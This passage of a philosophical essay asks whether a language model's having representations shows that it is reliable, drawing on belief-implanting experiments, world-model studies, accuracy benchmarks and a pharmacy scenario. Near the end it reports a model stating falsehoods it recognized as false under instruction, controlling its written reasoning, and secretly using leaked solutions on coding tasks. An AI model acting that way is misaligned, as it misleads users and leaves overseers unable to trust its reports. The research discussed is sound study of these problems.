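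The model might believe the tagged claim, or it might have learned to pretend that it does without saying so. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations from the middle of a network into words. When the original model read a false claim in the tag, the translation included words such as "false" and "wrong", but after training these words mostly disappeared. This counts against the trained model silently rejecting the claim, but training might instead have broken the connection between rejecting a claim and those words.

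The trained model dropped its claims more easily when challenged than models that had learned a single claim from documents. Further training that penalized the model for mentioning the tag raised the measured rate of belief. But as Sutradhar and Roger point out, training a model directly on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. A stronger test would be to put a claim in the tag in one conversation and its denial in another. If the model defended both equally well, we might say it accepts whatever is in the tag for the sake of the conversation, as the lawyer accepts that her client is innocent.

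These experiments don't test the mostly-correct claim directly, because each altered model was still right about a great deal. Slocum and colleagues implanted at most 20 false claims in one model at a time, and the ten thousand in the later experiment depended on the tag. But even one implanted claim can affect other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts.

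Researchers could test the mostly-correct claim directly by implanting more and more falsehoods until most of what a model accepted about some region was false, then checking whether it still used those claims consistently to plan journeys and convert currencies. They would have to avoid simply swapping one city for another, because if a model said of "Paris" everything that is true of Madrid, an interpreter could reasonably say that its word "Paris" means Madrid and that it has made no mistake. A mixture of unrelated errors would be harder to reinterpret as true. If the model still used them consistently, that would be evidence against the mostly-correct claim, though Davidson could reply that the model remained right about cities and journeys in general.

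### Predicting well with an incoherent map

In other experiments, researchers implant no falsehood, and a network predicts well even though the picture of the world recovered from its predictions makes no sense. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain how this can happen. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the disks, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore almost no evidence that a program represents the board.

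Their stricter tests check whether a network treats the same situation the same way however it arose, and whether it distinguishes different situations. For example, two taxi routes to the same destination may pass through the same corner, and from there the same continuations are legal. The taxi network trained on random drives distinguished different situations almost perfectly, but failed to treat matching ones alike about half the time. Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on recognizing that the same further clues were possible.

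If such a network had a coherent but false map, it should make the same mistakes at a given corner whichever way it arrived, whereas if it had only learned which turns tend to follow which, its mistakes should depend on the route. Failing to treat matching situations alike is therefore as much evidence against a coherent false map as against a true one.

But the later study of the taxi network's activations found that it had an accurate map, which it sometimes failed to use properly. Incoherent behavior can therefore come from a false map, from no map or from interference with an accurate one. Researchers need to alter the network's internal states to tell these causes apart. Geiger and colleagues similarly tie a state's content to its causal role, which includes what produces the state and what it leads to. If changing the state for one corner sends the taxi down the same nonexistent street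 from every direction, that is good evidence that the network falsely represents the street as real.

Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced three-quarters of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on random drives still completed 74 percent of its journeys legally. A network trained only on shortest routes completed fewer than 10 percent when they replaced one turn in ten. Similarly, an Othello network trained on tournament games failed as soon as its opponents made unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games did not. Probes for the board position had scored about the same on both Othello networks, so they did not reveal this weakness.

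In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others ran a different test on a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. To find out what it had learned about gravity, they gave it a small amount of information about a new task and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, its predictions should have tended toward the forces given by Newton's law. They didn't, and the formula that best described its force predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a network on the scale of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

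The network may misrepresent gravity, or it may represent orbits accurately and have no view about gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* contrasts Newton's laws, which explain why planets move as they do, with Kepler's geometric descriptions, which are enough to predict where they will go next. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's descriptions could predict where Mars will be next month without any opinion about how gravity weakens with distance. If someone pressed him for a figure for the force, his guess would be weak evidence of what he had believed before. The network's formula may likewise be weak evidence of what the network represents about gravity.

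To decide, researchers could look for an internal state that carries an estimate of the force and see whether changing it alters the predicted orbit. They could also check whether the same wrong formula fits the network's estimates for different solar systems. If it did, and if the predicted orbits depended on those estimates, we would have good reason to say that the network represents gravity falsely.

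Llama's implanted inverse cube law comes closer to meeting that standard. The model stated the law and solved problems with it, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. So Llama may have a better claim to represent gravity, despite having the law wrong, than a network that predicts planets' paths almost perfectly.

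## Whether having representations would show that a system is reliable

Suppose a pharmacy chain is considering a language model that would answer its pharmacists' questions about medicines. The vendor says that researchers have examined the model's activations and found that it represents drugs, doses and diseases. A manager might then reason as follows:

1. This system represents the world.
2. Whatever represents the world is largely correct.
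3. So this system is largely correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise, the mostly-correct claim, is open to doubt because several theories of content allow a system to represent the world and usually be wrong. But even if the claim is true, this argument gives the manager very little reason to trust the model.

### Looking for evidence other than accuracy

We often conclude that a system represents something because it gets things right. If the researchers reached their verdict because the model had answered 950 of 1,000 questions about medicines correctly, the manager could have learned the model's accuracy from that result alone. Truth probes have a similar problem, because researchers train them to match the right answers.

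The manager might reply that representation explains the 950 right answers and so gives us a reason to expect more, but that reason depends on the model's method and numbers being correct. Suppose the researchers found that the model calculates a child's dose by multiplying the child's weight by the recommended number of milligrams per kilogram, instead of repeating doses from its training text. It would then probably be right about a child whose weight was not in that text, because the method and the number are correct. A model that multiplied by the wrong number would represent doses just as clearly but get every child's dose wrong.

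The manager learns something new from the argument only if the evidence for representation is independent of the model's accuracy, such as evidence about how the model uses its internal states, how they are structured, or how they came about.

Evidence that a model uses a representation doesn't show that the representation is accurate, because models can act on falsehoods. Llama did so when it used the wrong temperature for cakes in code it wrote for an oven. Someone who holds that a mind must be mostly right to represent anything can reply that Llama was still right about most things, but we know that from its answers to other questions, not from its use of a false number.

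Structure in a system's states is also weak evidence that the system is reliable. Researchers might find that a network's states form something like a street plan, with each corner linked to its neighbors, before they compare the plan with any city. That would show that the states fit together, but false beliefs can fit together too. If the researchers then compare the plan with Manhattan and find that it matches, they have tested its accuracy.

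A model's history is more informative. If developers trained it on medical textbooks and penalized wrong answers, the manager has some reason to expect it to be right about medicines before anyone tests it. But she can draw that conclusion without deciding whether the model represents anything, just as a cook can trust a kitchen scale because the factory calibrated it. Her reason weakens as conditions differ more from those in training, for example when a new drug comes onto the market.

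### When failure counts against representation

The mostly-correct claim, that whatever represents the world is largely correct, also implies that a system that is mostly wrong does not represent the world. Some engineers may find this inference more tempting than the manager's argument, because it seems to explain why the system fails.

Sometimes an unreliable system does fail to represent its subject. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees all year has stopped measuring temperature, even though it will be correct on a few days. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is never correct, but it still measures temperature because its reading changes with the temperature, and anyone who knows about the fault can subtract five. Counting correct readings would wrongly rank the stuck thermometer above this one. Similarly, if a model gives a different dose every time someone asks about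 the same patient, and nothing inside it keeps track of the dose, we have good reason to deny that it has any belief about the dose. We don't have that reason if the model always gives ten times the right dose.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept a more careful version of this inference. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they write that if language models had no internal states meeting the paper's conditions, describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Accuracy is only one of those conditions, so a low score on one test wouldn't be enough to support that conclusion.

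Using accuracy alone leads to strange results. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on questions about particular people, places and other things, and sorts their responses into correct, wrong and declined. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8 percent of the questions correctly. But Llama declined far more often, so it answered only 30 percent wrongly, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma. If we count only the answers they gave, Llama was right about 56 percent of the time and Gemma about 40 percent. By the mostly-correct standard, Llama would represent this subject matter and Gemma wouldn't, although both got the same share of the questions right. Gemma could also qualify just by declining more of the questions it now gets wrong.

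A vendor could also use the inference as an excuse. Suppose the pharmacy's model labels two drugs as safe to take together when they are not. The vendor might reply that the model doesn't represent that interaction, so it hasn't made a mistake. This might be true of the model's internal states, but its output was still false, and a patient who takes both drugs is in just as much danger.

If a vendor can say, whenever its model does badly on a test, that the model doesn't represent that subject, then no test could disprove the vendor's claim that the model is mostly right about every subject it represents. But a pharmacist couldn't use that claim to decide which of the model's answers to trust.

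There is also a practical reason not to assume that a wrong answer has no belief behind it. If the model has a settled false belief about a drug, the same mistake will probably affect its answers about related doses and warnings, so those need checking too. If it was only guessing, asking again may be enough to expose the problem.

### High overall accuracy, low accuracy on hard questions

Suppose the manager is right that the model is largely correct. She still needs to know whether it will answer her pharmacists' questions correctly. She might test it on 1,000 obvious questions, such as whether insulin treats diabetes, and 100 hard ones about interactions between uncommon drugs.

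| Questions | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,100 | 1,030 | 93.6% |

The model is right about almost everything, but a pharmacist who asks only the hard questions will get a wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If half of her questions are hard, the model will be right 69.5 percent of the time. If it got every hard question wrong, its overall score would still be 90 percent. The manager could also raise the overall score to 98.4 percent by adding another 9,000 obvious questions, without improving the model. The problem of counting beliefs arises here too, and it affects patients.

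People don't choose their questions at random from everything a system believes. A pharmacist already knows that insulin treats diabetes, so she uses the model for things she doesn't know. Davidson's argument best supports the truth of beliefs about things in plain view, which she has the least reason to ask about.

Current models show how much the choice of questions matters. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of factual knowledge by a company that compares AI models. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not affect the score. When the company introduced the test, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero, so most gave at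 least as many wrong answers as right ones. It would be odd to conclude that they represented nothing, since the test left out the many easy questions they could answer. By September 2026, the best score had risen to 44.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The company explains that the questions had changed, not the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68 percent. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, despite its lower accuracy.

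We can work out how Carbon did this from its "hallucination rate", which was 11 percent. The name is misleading, because the rate isn't the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model fails to get right, including those it declines or answers only partly. If *c* is the share of right answers and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

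*c* − *w* = 0.54 and *w* = 0.11(1 − *c*),

which gives a *c* of about 0.59 and a *w* of about 0.05. Carbon was therefore right less often than Fable, but Fable was wrong more than four times as often. A pharmacist who can look things up elsewhere might prefer Carbon, because it more often leaves a question unanswered instead of getting it wrong.

The results also depend on the subject. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, it reported that models from three laboratories led in the six fields, and it advised people to choose a model based on their task. The pharmacy couldn't use an overall ranking to find out which model is best at answering questions about drugs.

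A mostly correct set of beliefs can produce a false answer to an everyday question through one oversight, and a high average can hide the error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five popular chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known myths. But on August 4, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to August 1, which was 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 who came in July. Both figures and the subtraction were correct, but the result included the people who arrived on August 1.

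On September 15, the chatbot DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether their answers were right or out of date. Users therefore couldn't tell from the tone which answers to check.

Newer language models may be more reliable than older ones in one respect but not in another. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 50 known quirks of language models. Newer models had almost stopped inventing academic references, but they approved of users' preferences more often than older models did. The analysis was a blog post without peer review, so we should treat its findings as preliminary.

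### Answers that don't express beliefs

All of these scores measure answers, which may not reflect what a model believes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that tests which score only accuracy reward models for guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or no answer. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point, on average, by guessing. If a wrong answer costs a point, as it effectively does in AA-Omniscience, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth

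*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so guessing pays only if *p* is above one half. Developers who choose models by the more lenient rule will tend to end up with models that guess. A wrong guess needn't express a false belief.

Models also differ in how readily they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' net scores were too close to distinguish. Someone who looked only at the number of wrong answers might conclude that the newer model had more false beliefs, when it may just have been more willing to answer.

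OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model will be right about everything, because some questions can't be answered. But models can still avoid stating falsehoods, it adds, by declining to answer when they are unsure. A model's reliability therefore depends partly on when it answers, which a theory of what makes its states represent the world doesn't settle.

### True beliefs and false statements

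A model may also believe the truth and say something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. They tried to measure the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness, yet they often lied when the researchers pressured them.

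The test checks whether a user or a developer's instructions can push a model to contradict what it says it believes. When Anthropic ran a version of the test with 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than several earlier Claude models. Following instructions, it wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized these claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

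Some of these cases may be closer to acting than to lying. If a man asks for a conspiracy theory to use in a play, the text he gets doesn't mislead him. But the instructions often come from the company that runs a chatbot, and its users may never see them. A reader who takes the text at face value will form a false belief, even though the model represented the facts correctly.

The test compares one of a model's answers with another, because researchers find out what the model believes by asking it. A model that told the same lie both times would therefore count as honest. Its written reasoning provides some further evidence, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes there.

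A simple calculation shows how much honesty matters. Suppose a model has the right belief about 95 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, but contradicts its belief one time in five, whether the belief is true or false. It will give the right answer

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

of the time, or 77 percent. A model that had the right belief about only 85 percent of the questions and always stated it would be more reliable. Even if most of a system's beliefs must be true, then, most of what it tells people need not be.

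Models, like people, can also mislead without saying anything false. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks where the solution was available, such as in an earlier version of the files. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. The code might work perfectly, but a manager would be mistaken to take it as evidence of how well the model can program.

### An argument meant for a different doubt

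Defenders of the argument from representation can fairly say that none of this counts against them. Brandom says the argument is aimed at global skepticism, meaning doubt about our beliefs in general. His version and Davidson's both allow for local errors, so neither implies that a believer would be right about drug interactions.

This is a good defense of the philosophers, but it doesn't help the manager. She wanted to know whether the model would be right about medicines, and the argument allows any particular subject to be an exception. If she had instead worried that the model was wrong about everything, the argument might answer that worry without helping her, because the model's states could be mostly true by being about text instead of medicines.

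Her confidence in an answer should depend on what she knows about the question, as well as on the general conclusion that the model's beliefs are mostly true. If all she knew was that 93.6 percent of those beliefs were true, she could reasonably be 93.6 percent confident in one picked at random. But once she knows that a question is about an interaction between uncommon drugs, she should use the figure for questions of that kind, which is 40 percent in the example. If she doesn't have that figure, the overall average is a poor substitute, because she has good reason to think these questions are harder than most.

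Tests on the questions her pharmacists ask would be much more useful. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internal states, for instance if it gives dependable estimates of its own uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a probability for each answer about drug interactions, and the answers it marks as 70 percent likely are right about seven times in ten. A pharmacist could then decide which answers to check before handing over the medicine, whether or not the model represents anything.
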